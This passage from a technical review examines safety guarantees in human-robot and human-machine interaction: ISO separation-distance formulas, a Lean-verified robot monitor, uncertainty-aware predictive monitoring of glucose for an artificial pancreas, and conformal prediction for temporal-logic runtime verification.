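where γ is a positive constant. If γ is 10 per second and the margin h is 0.2 metres, the margin may shrink by at most 2 metres per second. At 0.02 metres it may shrink by at most 0.2 metres per second. The margin can therefore approach zero but never go below it, provided the prediction is right and the arm can carry out the required acceleration. If no acceleration satisfies all the constraints, the controller brakes as hard as it can, so this design includes a backup as well as a shield.

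### How far a robot has to stay from a person

Factory robots that share a workspace with people often use speed and separation monitoring, which requires the robot to stay far enough away that it can stop before a person reaches it. In Simplex terms, the backup is a protective stop, and the switch compares the measured distance with the required protective separation distance.

The rules are in ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial robot applications that the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). The formula for the distance used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that it is now in Annex L of the standard and is binding. The annex that lists methods for checking compliance is only guidance, so engineers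 have some choice in how they demonstrate compliance.

To derive the distance, suppose a person starts walking towards the robot at speed v_h. The robot moves towards the person at speed v_r.

- During the reaction time T_r, the robot keeps moving at full speed and covers v_r × T_r.
- It then brakes for the stopping time T_s and covers the stopping distance S_s.
- The person keeps walking throughout and covers v_h × (T_r + T_s).

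The formula adds three margins, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, define as follows. C is how far a part of the body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. The required distance is

S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

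If the robot brakes at a constant rate a, then T_s = v_r/a and S_s = v_r²/(2a). The table uses Parma and colleagues' settings, which are a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a single margin of 0.25 metres:

| Robot speed | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot brakes | Margin | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
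| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.04 m | 0.01 m | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.08 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.52 m | 0.30 m | 0.80 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |

Engineers can also solve the formula for the robot's speed. With a person 1 metre away, this robot may move at up to about 0.56 metres per second. At a robot speed of 1 metre per second, every extra 0.1 seconds the software takes to react adds 0.26 metres to the required distance.

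Omitting a term can make the distance too short. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* leaves out the stopping distance because its framework is designed to avoid stopping the robot. At 1 metre per second, this shortens the distance by 0.2 metres, which the robot will need if it does have to stop.

### A person who may always be walking towards the robot

This formula models a person as a single speed. It leaves out goals, habits, fatigue and beliefs, so engineers need no data about the people who will work in the cell. It also allows for the worst case in direction, that anyone nearby may be walking straight at the robot.

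The formula is less conservative about speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the approach speeds in ISO 13855, a related standard, as 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2 for a reaching hand or arm. Some researchers call 1.6 the worst case, but Himmelsbach and colleagues call it an average operator speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.65 metres in the 0.55 seconds that the robot in the table needs to stop from 1 metre per second. That is 0.77 metres more than the formula allows for, and about three times the margin, so the guarantee only covers people who walk.

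Some researchers assume that a person moves more slowly than the standard walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small. With the paper's other settings, this gives a distance of about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.53 metres at the standard speed.

The formula also assumes that stopping is safe and takes a predictable time. This is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid robot has to keep its balance while it stops. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety*, the robot's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only use the longest time they have measured.

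ISO 10218-2 does not cover healthcare or service robots that the public can access. The hospital robots in Lestingi and colleagues' studies are therefore outside its scope, even though they work with people who are more vulnerable than factory staff.

### What the worst case costs

The robot loses time whenever somebody is close but not actually approaching. Parma and colleagues measured this in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, in which an arm repeated a pick-and-place task near a recorded person. One controller used the constant walking speed. Two others predicted the person's movement from measured speed and acceleration:

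| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Constant walking speed | 41 | 100% |
| Prediction, free to leave its path | 994 | 63% |
| Prediction, kept close to its path | 789 | 93% |

The constant-speed controller took about six minutes per lap, and the last controller took 19 seconds. The exact ratio depends on how often the recorded person came near. An optimiser had tuned the controllers' settings for speed as well as accuracy and safety.

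The faster robot also has a weaker safety guarantee. In a physical test with live tracking of a person, the separation sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards them, because the person approached faster than the controller predicted and the arm could not reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, but the robot would then gain fewer extra laps. Their test shows that the guarantee depends on how people move, although they conclude that the method "mathematically guarantees safety".

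Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, kept the assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and sought to raise productivity by adjusting the size of the protective zone. In many cells, a scanner stops the robot when anybody enters this fixed zone. A larger zone allows a higher robot speed but causes more stops for people who are only passing by. The researchers used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts, replayed the recordings against different zone sizes, and recommended the size that would lose the least time.

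In one of the two factory cells the researchers tested, the recommended distance was 1.435 metres instead of 1.744. Productivity rose by 9 per cent on average across both cells. Two cells are little evidence, and confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the full data. The method does not weaken the safety case, because every candidate zone satisfies the distance formula and a safety engineer reviews the recommendation. A camera error can lead to a poor choice of zone, but not to a missed stop. The researchers still could not find a third company to take part. Companies worried about data protection, and the two participants were reluctant to change an approved safety design because that requires a new risk assessment.

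Himmelsbach and colleagues propose dropping the walking term when the approaching object is a vehicle. For the robot in the table moving at 1 metre per second, this would cut the distance from 1.48 to 0.60 metres. Their system treats anything warmer than 24 °C as a person. They point out that mistaking a warm vehicle for a person only causes delay. Mistaking a person for a vehicle is dangerous because it removes the term that protects people. With their wide-angle camera, they could not reliably tell a person from the background beyond 2 metres.

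### LeanSafeHRC, a monitor with machine-checked proofs

The separation formula determines when a robot must stop, but the software that makes the decision can contain errors. Engineers often verify a model and then write a separate program that may differ from the model. In Rashid's LeanSafeHRC, by contrast, the functions that run are the same ones that the theorems describe.

The monitor first rates the risk from the distance between person and robot as safe, warning or danger. Other readings can then raise this rating. Excessive speed raises it to at least warning and excessive force to at least danger, while an emergency signal always makes it an emergency. A policy table specifies which of four actions are permissible at each level, and the monitor chooses the mildest:

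| Risk | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Chosen | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Warning | Forbidden | Chosen | Permitted | Permitted |
| Danger | Forbidden | Forbidden | Chosen | Permitted |
| Emergency | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Chosen |

Besides the theorem that additional violations never lower the rating, Rashid proved the following for every set of limits and every combination of readings:

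- Policy soundness: the monitor chooses only actions that the table permits.
- Safe continuation: the robot continues unrestricted only if the risk is safe.
- Minimal intervention: no permitted action is milder than the chosen one.
- Determinism: the same limits and readings always produce the same action.

These theorems follow almost directly from the way Rashid built the monitor, so they were not hard to prove. They are useful because Lean rechecks them whenever somebody changes the code.

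Rashid also ran the monitor on seven example situations. The robot continued when nobody was present and when a person was at a safe distance. It slowed down when a person was fairly close or when it was moving too fast, and made a protective stop when a person was very close or when the force was too high. The emergency signal produced an emergency stop.

The proofs do not show that the limits are sensible. An engineer could set the stop distance to 1 centimetre and every theorem would still hold. The monitor also checks speed and distance against separate fixed limits, even though the distance a robot needs grows with its speed. For the robot in the earlier table, a maximum speed of 1 metre per second would require a stop distance of at least 1.48 metres. If a fault pushed the robot to 2 metres per second, it would need 2.87 metres, but with the person 2 metres away the monitor would only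 command it to slow down.

The proofs also don't cover the sensors. If a detector misses a person, the monitor receives the same input as in an empty workspace and lets the robot continue. The monitor also evaluates each moment separately, with no memory or prediction, so it cannot check a deadline or respond to a steadily shrinking distance. Rashid plans to add temporal and predictive monitoring. So far the monitor has run without a physical robot or live sensor data. Rashid also reports no execution times, which an engineer would need to calculate the reaction time in the separation formula.

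## Monitoring predictions from a learned model of the person

Injected insulin acts slowly, so an alarm that sounds only once a patient's blood glucose is too low comes too late for a smaller dose to prevent the problem. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore learn a model from data, use it to predict the next half hour, check the prediction against a formal specification and change the machine's behaviour if the prediction violates it.

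They work at runtime because formal methods for human-machine interaction have mostly modelled it at design time, while human behaviour is uncertain and safe decisions have to be made quickly. One of their examples of design-time work is the stochastic game between a drone and its operator. Lu Feng, who led that study, also co-wrote this one and now argues on a university research page that offline guarantees are not enough for systems that act in changing physical and human environments.

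The main case is type 1 diabetes, in which the pancreas produces little or no insulin. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that calculates the dose. Glucose should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Dong and colleagues point out that checking the controller's doses does not guarantee that glucose stays in this range, because glucose also depends on the sensor, the pump, the patient's metabolism and what the patient eats.

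### From sensor readings to a flowpipe

The forecast covers ten steps of three minutes each, and the program produces it as follows:

1. A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, takes in the last 30 minutes of data. These are glucose readings, carbohydrates eaten, insulin delivered, several glucose risk scores and the time of day.
2. The network predicts glucose at each step of the next 30 minutes.
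3. The program repeats the prediction 30 times, randomly changing the network's internal connections each time.
4. At each step, it fits a normal distribution to the 30 predictions and takes the 95 per cent interval.

The ten intervals form a flowpipe. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2020) introduced this use of the term for forecasts of air quality and traffic. An ordinary recurrent network always gives the same forecast for the same data. With the random changes, known as dropout, the forecasts vary, and their spread serves as an estimate of the network's uncertainty.

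Dong and colleagues consider four kinds of dropout. Two switch connections off, either individually or all of a neuron's at once. The other two multiply connections by random numbers that average 1. Each kind has a setting p, which they call the dropout rate, although a higher p means that more connections survive. At p = 0.8, the first two kinds keep 80 per cent of connections on average.

The width of the interval depends on a detail that the two studies leave unclear. Ma and colleagues define it as the mean plus or minus a multiple of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions and N is the number of repetitions. This is the usual interval for an average, and it shrinks as the program repeats the prediction more often. But when they calculate how confident a verdict is, they use the whole normal curve, without dividing by √N. Suppose 30 predictions have a mean of 80 mg/dL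 and a standard deviation of 10:

| Method | 95 per cent interval | Entirely above 70? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the average (σ/√N) | 76.4 to 83.6 | Yes |
| Interval for a single prediction (σ) | 60.4 to 99.6 | No |

The narrow interval shows where the average of many more repetitions would probably lie, not where the patient's glucose will be. Dong and colleagues do not give a formula for their interval, so readers cannot tell which version their monitor used.

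### Checking a requirement against a flowpipe

A flowpipe contains infinitely many possible glucose curves, and ordinary signal temporal logic (STL) checks one curve at a time. Ma and colleagues therefore extended STL to STL with Uncertainty (STL-U), in which each comparison has a confidence level. For example, a formula can require predicted glucose to stay above 70 for the next 30 minutes at 95 per cent confidence.

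A flowpipe strongly satisfies such a comparison if every value in the interval meets the requirement, and weakly satisfies it if at least one does. Ma and colleagues recommend strong satisfaction for strict requirements such as safety and weak satisfaction for softer goals such as saving energy. The analyst can also leave the confidence level open and find the levels at which the flowpipe strongly satisfies the formula. With a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, "above 70" holds strongly at any level below about 68 per cent, because 70 is one standard deviation below the mean.

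Strong and weak satisfaction do not indicate how serious a predicted violation is. A flowpipe that dips to 69 and one that dips to 40 both fail to strongly satisfy "above 70", although they call for different doses. Dong and colleagues therefore replace the single robustness degree of ordinary STL with an interval from the worst case to the best. If the flowpipe at some step runs from a to b, and two formulas φ and ψ have robustness intervals [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂], the rules are:

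- x > c has the interval [a − c, b − c]
- not φ has the interval [−u₁, −l₁]
- φ and ψ has the interval [min(l₁, l₂), min(u₁, u₂)]
- φ or ψ has the interval [max(l₁, l₂), max(u₁, u₂)]
- "always φ" takes the minimum of the lower ends over time, and the minimum of the upper ends
- "eventually φ" takes the two maximums instead

The rule for "or" follows from the rules for "not" and "and". "Until" combines minimums and maximums in the same way.

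Dong and colleagues illustrate the rules with a flowpipe that falls towards low glucose. The requirement is that glucose always stay above 70:

| Time | Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Robustness interval |
|---|---|---|
| t₂ | 60 to 80 | [−10, 10] |
| t₃ | 40 to 65 | [−30, −5] |
| Whole period | | [−30, −5] |

In the last row, the lower bound is the lower of −10 and −30, and the upper bound is the lower of 10 and −5. Earlier steps do not affect the result because glucose is higher there. Glucose falls 5 mg/dL below the limit in the best case and 30 mg/dL below it in the worst. If only the steps up to t₂ were considered, the interval would be [−10, 10], so a violation would be possible but not certain.

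If the lower end of the interval is positive, the flowpipe strongly satisfies the formula, as defined earlier, and if the upper end is negative, it does not satisfy the formula even weakly. Dong and colleagues prove this by working through the rules one at a time. The check is fast. Ma and colleagues' unoptimised prototype took about 281 seconds to check 130,000 flowpipes, or roughly two milliseconds each, whereas an artificial pancreas has three minutes between steps.

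### When interval rules are too cautious

The rules calculate an interval for each part of a formula and then combine the intervals, without keeping track of which value of x produced which end. Consider the statement "x is positive or x is not positive", which is true of every number. If the forecast for x runs from −2 to 3, the calculation is:

- "x is positive" has the interval [−2, 3]
- "x is not positive" has the interval [−3, 2]
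- the whole statement has the interval [max(−2, −3), max(3, 2)] = [−2, 3]

The lower end is negative, so the monitor reports a possible violation of a statement that is always true. The −2 and the −3 come from opposite ends of the forecast, and x cannot be at both ends at once.

The definitions in Ma and colleagues' paper have the same effect. Under them, a flowpipe strongly satisfies "not φ" exactly when it does not weakly satisfy φ. The statement above is equivalent to "not (x is not positive and x is positive)". One value in the interval makes the first part of the bracketed statement true and another makes the second part true, so the flowpipe weakly satisfies the bracketed statement and therefore does not strongly satisfy the whole statement.

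The same example shows that weak satisfaction can be too permissive. A flowpipe from −2 to 3 weakly satisfies "x is positive and x is negative", although no number is both. Ma and colleagues use this pair in their appendix to show that their rules for negation are consistent. The rules are consistent, but the informal description of weak satisfaction, that some value in the interval satisfies the formula, fails for some combined formulas.

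These errors can only make the robustness interval too wide. A positive lower end still guarantees that every curve in the flowpipe meets the requirement, so the monitor may raise false alarms but will not miss a violation as long as the real curve stays inside the flowpipe.

The problem hardly matters for glucose. Suppose the forecast runs from 60 to 200 and the requirement is to stay between 70 and 180. The rules give a robustness interval of [−20, 120]. The lower end is exact, because glucose could reach 200, which is 20 above the limit. The upper end is too high, because the best possible glucose value, 125, is only 55 from either limit. The insulin controller is unaffected because it uses only lower ends. The problem matters more when a requirement contains the same quantity on both sides of an "or". *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) avoids combining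 intervals this way by constructing an interval for the robustness of the whole trajectory.

### Choosing the width of the flowpipe

The width of the flowpipe a given network produces depends on the kind of dropout and the value of p. Engineers often choose the settings whose flowpipes most reliably contain the true curve, but this favours wide flowpipes. For example, a forecast of 20 to 400 mg/dL would nearly always be right but would be useless to a controller.

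Dong and colleagues choose the settings with a loss function, a score in which lower is better. It compares each flowpipe with the glucose curve that actually followed:

loss = −β × R + (1 − β) × D

R is higher when the flowpipe agrees with the real outcome by a wider margin. It equals the lower end of the robustness interval if the real curve met the requirement, and minus the upper end if the curve violated it. D is the distance by which the real curve falls outside the flowpipe, summed over all steps. The weight β was 0.5 in the diabetes experiments.

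For example, suppose the requirement is "above 70" and real glucose stays at 85 for ten steps. Three constant flowpipes would score as follows:

| Flowpipe (mg/dL) | R | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 110 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| 80 to 90 | 10 | 0 | −5 |
| 90 to 100 | 20 | 50 | 15 |

The first flowpipe contains the real curve but is too wide to show that the patient is safe. The third is as narrow as the second but misses the curve at every step. The second scores best, but a method that only counted how often a flowpipe contained the real curve would rate it no higher than the first.

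The loss is used only to select the kind of dropout and the value of p, on data set aside for this, and not to retrain the network. Switching off individual connections worked best for adults (p = 0.8) and adolescents (p = 0.9), while random multiplication of whole neurons worked best for children (p = 0.9).

To compare loss functions, Dong and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Here it is

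F1 = S ÷ (S + (M + A)/2)

where S is the number of safe periods the monitor correctly predicted to be safe, M the number of violations it missed and A the number of false alarms. Their loss scored 0.93 for adults, 0.71 for adolescents and 0.90 for children. A loss that rewarded only capturing the real curve scored 0.66, 0.38 and 0.68. Ma and colleagues' earlier loss, which uses strong and weak satisfaction but no margins, came in between with 0.88, 0.60 and 0.81.

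The loss penalizes a missed violation and a false alarm equally if the margins are the same. For a patient, an unnecessary alarm before a meal is a nuisance, but missing a severe drop in glucose at night could be fatal. A safety-critical version could give missed violations more weight.

### From a predicted margin to an insulin dose

The controller that Dong and colleagues modify normally delivers a constant background dose, calculated from body weight, and an extra dose with each meal. Their version changes the background dose according to the worst predicted value:

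| Worst prediction | Margin | Background dose |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose below 50 | Below −20 against "above 70" | None |
| Glucose from 50 to 70 | −20 to 0 against "above 70" | 80% of normal |
| Glucose from 180 to 250 | −70 to 0 against "below 180" | 120% of normal |
| Glucose above 250 | Below −70 against "below 180" | 150% of normal |

The thresholds and percentages follow medical guidelines. In the earlier example, with a worst-case margin of −30, the pump would stop background insulin entirely. The controller checks for low glucose first, so if the flowpipe runs from 65 to 260, the controller cuts the dose to 80 per cent, although the upper edge alone would raise it to 150 per cent. This priority is sensible because nobody can take insulin back after the pump has delivered it. However, with this order of checks, an unnecessarily wide flowpipe can deprive a patient with high glucose of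 insulin.

The controller can also give the meal dose early, because taking insulin 15 to 30 minutes before a meal improves glucose control. Starting 45 minutes before the planned meal, it gives the dose as soon as the current reading and the forecast are both high enough. If this has not happened by the time the meal starts, it gives the dose then without checking the forecast again.

This rule assumes that the patient will eat as planned. A patient who tells the system about a 1 o'clock lunch may already have the full dose at 12.15, and the controller cannot undo it if a meeting delays lunch or the patient eats only a salad. At 12.15, the half-hour forecast would not yet reach the planned meal. Dong and colleagues describe their approach as accounting for uncertain human behaviour, but the published rules treat the time of the meal as known.

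### How early the warnings came

The experiments used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for preclinical tests on virtual patients. Dong and colleagues simulated ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children for 85 days each, and trained one network for each age group. They used 70 days of each patient's data for training, 5 for choosing the dropout settings and 10 for testing.

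They compared their monitor with one that checked only the average forecast from the same network. Warning time is the interval between the first alarm and the actual hazard, where a hazard is an episode of low or high glucose:

| Virtual patients | Warning, average only | Warning, flowpipe | F1, average only | F1, flowpipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 min | 23.0 min | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 9.2 min | 23.1 min | 0.78 | 0.71 |
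| Children | 10.6 min | 18.7 min | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Part of this gain is automatic, because the edge of a flowpipe crosses a limit no later than its centre does, so a monitor that checks the edge never warns later than one that checks the centre. Longer warning time alone is also weak evidence, since a monitor that sounded the alarm continuously would have the longest. The adult result is convincing because the F1 score, which false alarms lower, also rose. The score fell for adolescents, and Dong and colleagues suggest that adolescents' glucose is harder to predict because it varies more.

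The adolescent score of 0.71 may be worse than that of a monitor that never raised an alarm. About 23 per cent of the adolescent data contained violations. If the same is true of the test periods, such a monitor would score 77 ÷ (77 + 23/2), or 0.87, because F1 as defined here does not count correct alarms. Dong and colleagues do not report false alarms separately, but on the same assumption, the flowpipe monitor must have raised them in between 28 and 45 per cent of the safe periods. A patient who received that many would probably start to ignore them.

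Warning times also differed between high and low glucose, which the averages don't show. For children, the flowpipe monitor gave 27.7 minutes' warning of high glucose but 13.1 minutes' warning of low glucose. The increase in warning time was statistically significant in all three groups, but the tests treated every hazard as a separate observation (128 for adults, for example), even though each group had only ten patients.

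### One week with the new controller

Dong and colleagues then ran the monitor and the modified controller together for seven simulated days, and compared them with the simulator's standard controller:

| Virtual patients | Time in range | Time below 70 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90.9% → 96.3% | 4.8% → 2.4% | 4.3% → 1.3% |
| Adolescents | 80.9% → 85.2% | 4.2% → 3.3% | 14.9% → 11.5% |
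| Children | 63.6% → 74.8% | 29.4% → 19.3% | 7.0% → 5.9% |

Time in range increased significantly in all three groups, by 2 hours and 40 minutes a day for children. The average number of hazards also fell in every group, but the drop was significant only for adults (p = 0.01, compared with 0.09 for adolescents and 0.33 for children). With ten patients per group, a real improvement could easily fail to reach significance.

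The requirement "always between 70 and 180" is too strict for judging these results, since no group came close to meeting it all week. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for the total time a condition holds. Its artificial pancreas example requires that, over 24 hours, glucose be in range at least 70 per cent of the time, below 70 less than 4 per cent and above 180 less than 25 per cent. A reading every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, so a day breaks the 4 per cent limit as soon as it has a twelfth reading below 70.

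By these limits, the averages for adults and adolescents moved from narrowly failing to passing, because time below 70 mg/dL fell under 4 per cent. Children passed the 70 per cent target but still had low glucose 19.3 per cent of the time, which is nearly five times the limit and more than four and a half hours a day. The controller would therefore not be acceptable for a real child with those readings.

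The comparison does not show how much the flowpipe contributed. Unlike the standard controller, the new one adjusts the background dose and gives meal insulin earlier. Dong and colleagues did not test either change alone or run the new rules with a monitor that checks only the average forecast. Earlier meal doses might account for much of the improvement.

No human took part in any of these experiments. The network mostly models how glucose responds to insulin and food. Meals enter as data after the patient has eaten, and the published network does not predict whether someone will skip a meal, misjudge its carbohydrates or switch off an alarm. The training and test data come from different days of the same virtual patients, so the results do not show how well the forecasts would work for a new patient.

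### Simulated drivers

The second case, in the paper's appendix, is about driver behaviour, but the drivers are programs. In the simulator CARLA, a cautious and an aggressive driving program each follow another car along a straight road. The requirement is that acceleration always stay between −6 and 6 metres per second squared, which rules out hard braking as well as sudden acceleration. The network predicts the next two seconds from the last three seconds of data.

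The controller adjusts the brake and accelerator according to the worst predicted margin. It tolerates predicted violations of less than 3, so it does little until the flowpipe reaches 9 metres per second squared in either direction. If it then predicts only hard braking, it sets the brake slightly above its average over the last five steps. For example, a worst margin of −5 gives a setting 12.5 per cent above that average. The brake setting never exceeds 0.6, where 1 is full braking.

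| Simulated driver | Warning time | F1 score | Average hazards | Following distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.13 → 1.70 s | 0.15 → 0.87 | 4.88 → 0.51 | 14.5 → 20.0 m | 4.46 → 4.40 m/s |
| Aggressive | 0.45 → 1.50 s | 0.41 → 0.90 | 4.18 → 0.52 | 12.6 → 20.3 m | 4.67 → 4.36 m/s |

The number of hazards fell by almost 90 per cent, and the car kept a greater distance with little loss of speed. But a hazard here means strong acceleration or braking, and the brake limit would reduce hard braking even without a forecast. The formula doesn't include distance or collisions, so a car that braked too gently and hit the one in front could satisfy it until the impact. As printed, the rules also release the brake completely when the car is below a minimum speed, so they could not stop it behind a stationary vehicle. Dong and colleagues report no collision figures. A requirement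 for real traffic would need a minimum distance that takes priority over smooth braking, and the paper lists priorities between requirements as future work.

### Predictions tested with real people and robots

Dong and colleagues also leave real-world tests to future work. In the dissertation *Safety Monitor and Counterfactual Explanations for Learning-Enabled CPS*, Dong (2025) generates explanations showing which other sequence of actions would have led to a better outcome, and uses temporal logic to keep those alternatives consistent with safety requirements. This could help a patient understand what went wrong after a bad night, but the abstract mentions only case studies in healthcare and autonomous systems.

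Other groups have tested learned predictions with people, although without STL-U. *AToM* (2025) describes a robot that adapts its predictions to each person over repeated encounters. Ten participants new to the robot each walked through a doorway 20 times while it tried to get through too. One participant always went first after the fifth round. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. The robot became more efficient whenever a participant behaved consistently, because its predictions improved. There were no collisions in the 200 rounds. If the rounds were independent, the collision rate is below about 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This is encouraging for a small study but far from enough for a safety case.

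Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025) use a method closer to Dong and colleagues' in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*. A recurrent network forecasts the position of a person's palm, and a robot arm keeps a larger distance when the forecast is less certain. The network outputs a variance for each coordinate, so the program does not have to estimate uncertainty by repeating the prediction with dropout. The researchers tested the arm with human operators and with an artificial hand moved by a second robot, since a person cannot repeat exactly the same movement for every controller. They report about ten times fewer intrusions into the robot's safety zone than with existing methods of the same type. Some intrusions still occurred, so the larger distance reduces the risk but does not guarantee that the hand stays outside the zone.

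*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) feeds the forecast into a formal safety check. Cameras track 13 of a person's joints, and a network uses two seconds of movement to predict the next 0.4 seconds. Before each step, the robot plans that step followed by a complete stop. It carries out the plan only if the space it will occupy does not overlap with any space the person might occupy before the stop. Otherwise it continues with its last approved plan, which also ends in a stop.

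The learned forecast makes this check much less restrictive. The standard alternative assumes that any part of the body may move at 2 metres per second in any direction. On recorded movements, the median region for a joint was 0.686 cubic metres under that assumption and 0.090 cubic metres with the forecast, equivalent to spheres with radii of about 55 and 28 centimetres. The robot can therefore work closer to somebody who is moving predictably.

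Thumm and colleagues also handle input that is unlike the training data, which Dong and colleagues' monitor does not address. Their program scores how unfamiliar each image is. If the score is too high, the program replaces the measured pose with the one it predicted earlier. It accepts new forecasts again after three valid images in a row. This reduced the share of time without enough valid poses from 16.6 to 12.6 per cent.

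In the physical tests, a robot arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but Thumm and colleagues do not say how many tests they ran. The forecast took a median of 66 milliseconds on a powerful computer, while the camera delivered an image every 40 milliseconds, so the program must either skip images or process several at once. The timing is not yet guaranteed, so a correct forecast could arrive after the robot needed it.

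In the largest study with people, *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 participants drove in a realistic car-racing simulator with a program that could correct their steering, accelerator and brake. The program learned a number for each combination of situation and driver action by trial and error in the simulator, without predicting what the driver would do. This number estimates the smallest safety margin that would follow if the driver took the action now and the program then drove as safely as it could. A negative number means that the car will leave the track or hit another car even with the best possible response.

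A simple filter of this kind lets the driver do anything until the last moment and then takes over completely. Oh and colleagues' filter instead makes small corrections earlier, choosing the safe action closest to the driver's own. It improved safety and satisfaction over unaided driving without reducing drivers' sense of control. Drivers also felt more comfortable and more in control than with the last-moment filter, and the car was at least as safe. The participants had very different levels of skill, but the filter did not need separate models for them because it uses only the driver's current action. It has no formal guarantee because a neural network estimates the margins. The approach also depends on being able to correct the car within a fraction of a second, whereas an artificial pancreas has to choose its dose before the effects of the patient's next meal appear.

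## How far the predictions can be trusted

The diabetes monitor will not miss a violation as long as the patient's glucose stays inside the flowpipe. The flowpipe consists of ten 95 per cent intervals, and the glucose is less likely to stay inside all ten than inside any one of them.

### Ten intervals at once

Suppose each interval contains the true value 95 per cent of the time. The chance of a miss is 5 per cent at any one step, so the chance of at least one miss in ten steps is at most 10 × 5 = 50 per cent. This limit, called the union bound, holds however the errors at different steps are related. It guarantees only a 50 per cent chance that every interval in the half hour contains the true value. If the errors were independent, that chance would be 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 per cent.

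Real errors tend to occur together, since a forecast that is too high after 12 minutes is usually still too high after 15. Joint coverage is therefore probably better than 60 per cent, but the stated level alone is not enough to work out how much better. To guarantee 95 per cent joint coverage over all ten steps, each interval needs 99.5 per cent coverage. For a normal distribution, this widens the interval from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If a forecast has a mean of 80 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 10, the lower edge drops from 60 to 52, so the monitor raises more alarms.

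It is also unclear whether dropout intervals contain the true glucose value 95 per cent of the time at a single step. The spread of the 30 predictions reflects only the random changes to the network, not other sources of error, such as a snack the patient forgot to report. Dong and colleagues report F1 scores but not the share of real glucose curves that stayed inside the flowpipe, which anyone with the test data could calculate.

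### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin around future forecasts. Engineers run a finished forecasting program on 99 recorded runs that it was not trained on. They note one error for each run, such as the largest gap between forecast and reality at any of the ten steps. They then sort the 99 errors and use the 95th smallest as the margin. The error in the next run has at least a 95 per cent probability of falling within it.

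The proof is a counting argument that assumes the runs are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. Independent runs from the same source are always exchangeable. The next run brings the number of errors to 100, and under this assumption its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places from smallest to largest. The error lies within the margin if it is among the 95 smallest, which has a probability of 95%.

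With n calibration runs and a permitted failure probability of δ, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. If k is greater than n, there is no finite margin. A 95 per cent guarantee therefore needs at least 19 runs, and a 99.5 per cent guarantee at least 199.

The argument does not require a normal distribution or a good forecasting program, since a bad program gets a wide margin. It also solves the problem of the ten intervals, because the largest gap in a run is a single number that covers all ten steps. An engineer could apply it to the dropout network without retraining.

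The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets and over people. An unlucky calibration set gives a margin that is too small, so with 99 runs, about one set in ten leads to real coverage below 92 per cent. If nine in ten runs come from patients whose glucose is easy to predict, and the margin covers 99 per cent of those runs, coverage for the remaining patients can be as low as 59 per cent and the guarantee still holds.

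### From a margin to a temporal-logic formula

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply the same argument to the robustness degree of an STL formula. Their direct method has four steps:

1. For each calibration run, compute the robustness of the forecast and the robustness of what really happened.
2. Subtract the second from the first. A positive difference means that the forecast was too optimistic.
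3. Sort the differences and take the one in the position given by the rule above. Call it C.
4. At runtime, give the all-clear only if the robustness of the forecast is greater than C.

Suppose glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL and C is 12 mg/dL. The monitor then gives the all-clear only if the lowest forecast value is above 82 mg/dL.

Lindemann and colleagues conclude that, if the forecast passes this test, the formula holds with probability at least 1 − δ. They add in a footnote that their probabilities are unconditional, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. With δ at 5 per cent, the forecast can be too optimistic by more than C in up to 5 per cent of all runs. If the monitor gives the all-clear in only a fifth of runs, those errors could all fall within that fifth, and up to a quarter of the all-clears would be wrong.

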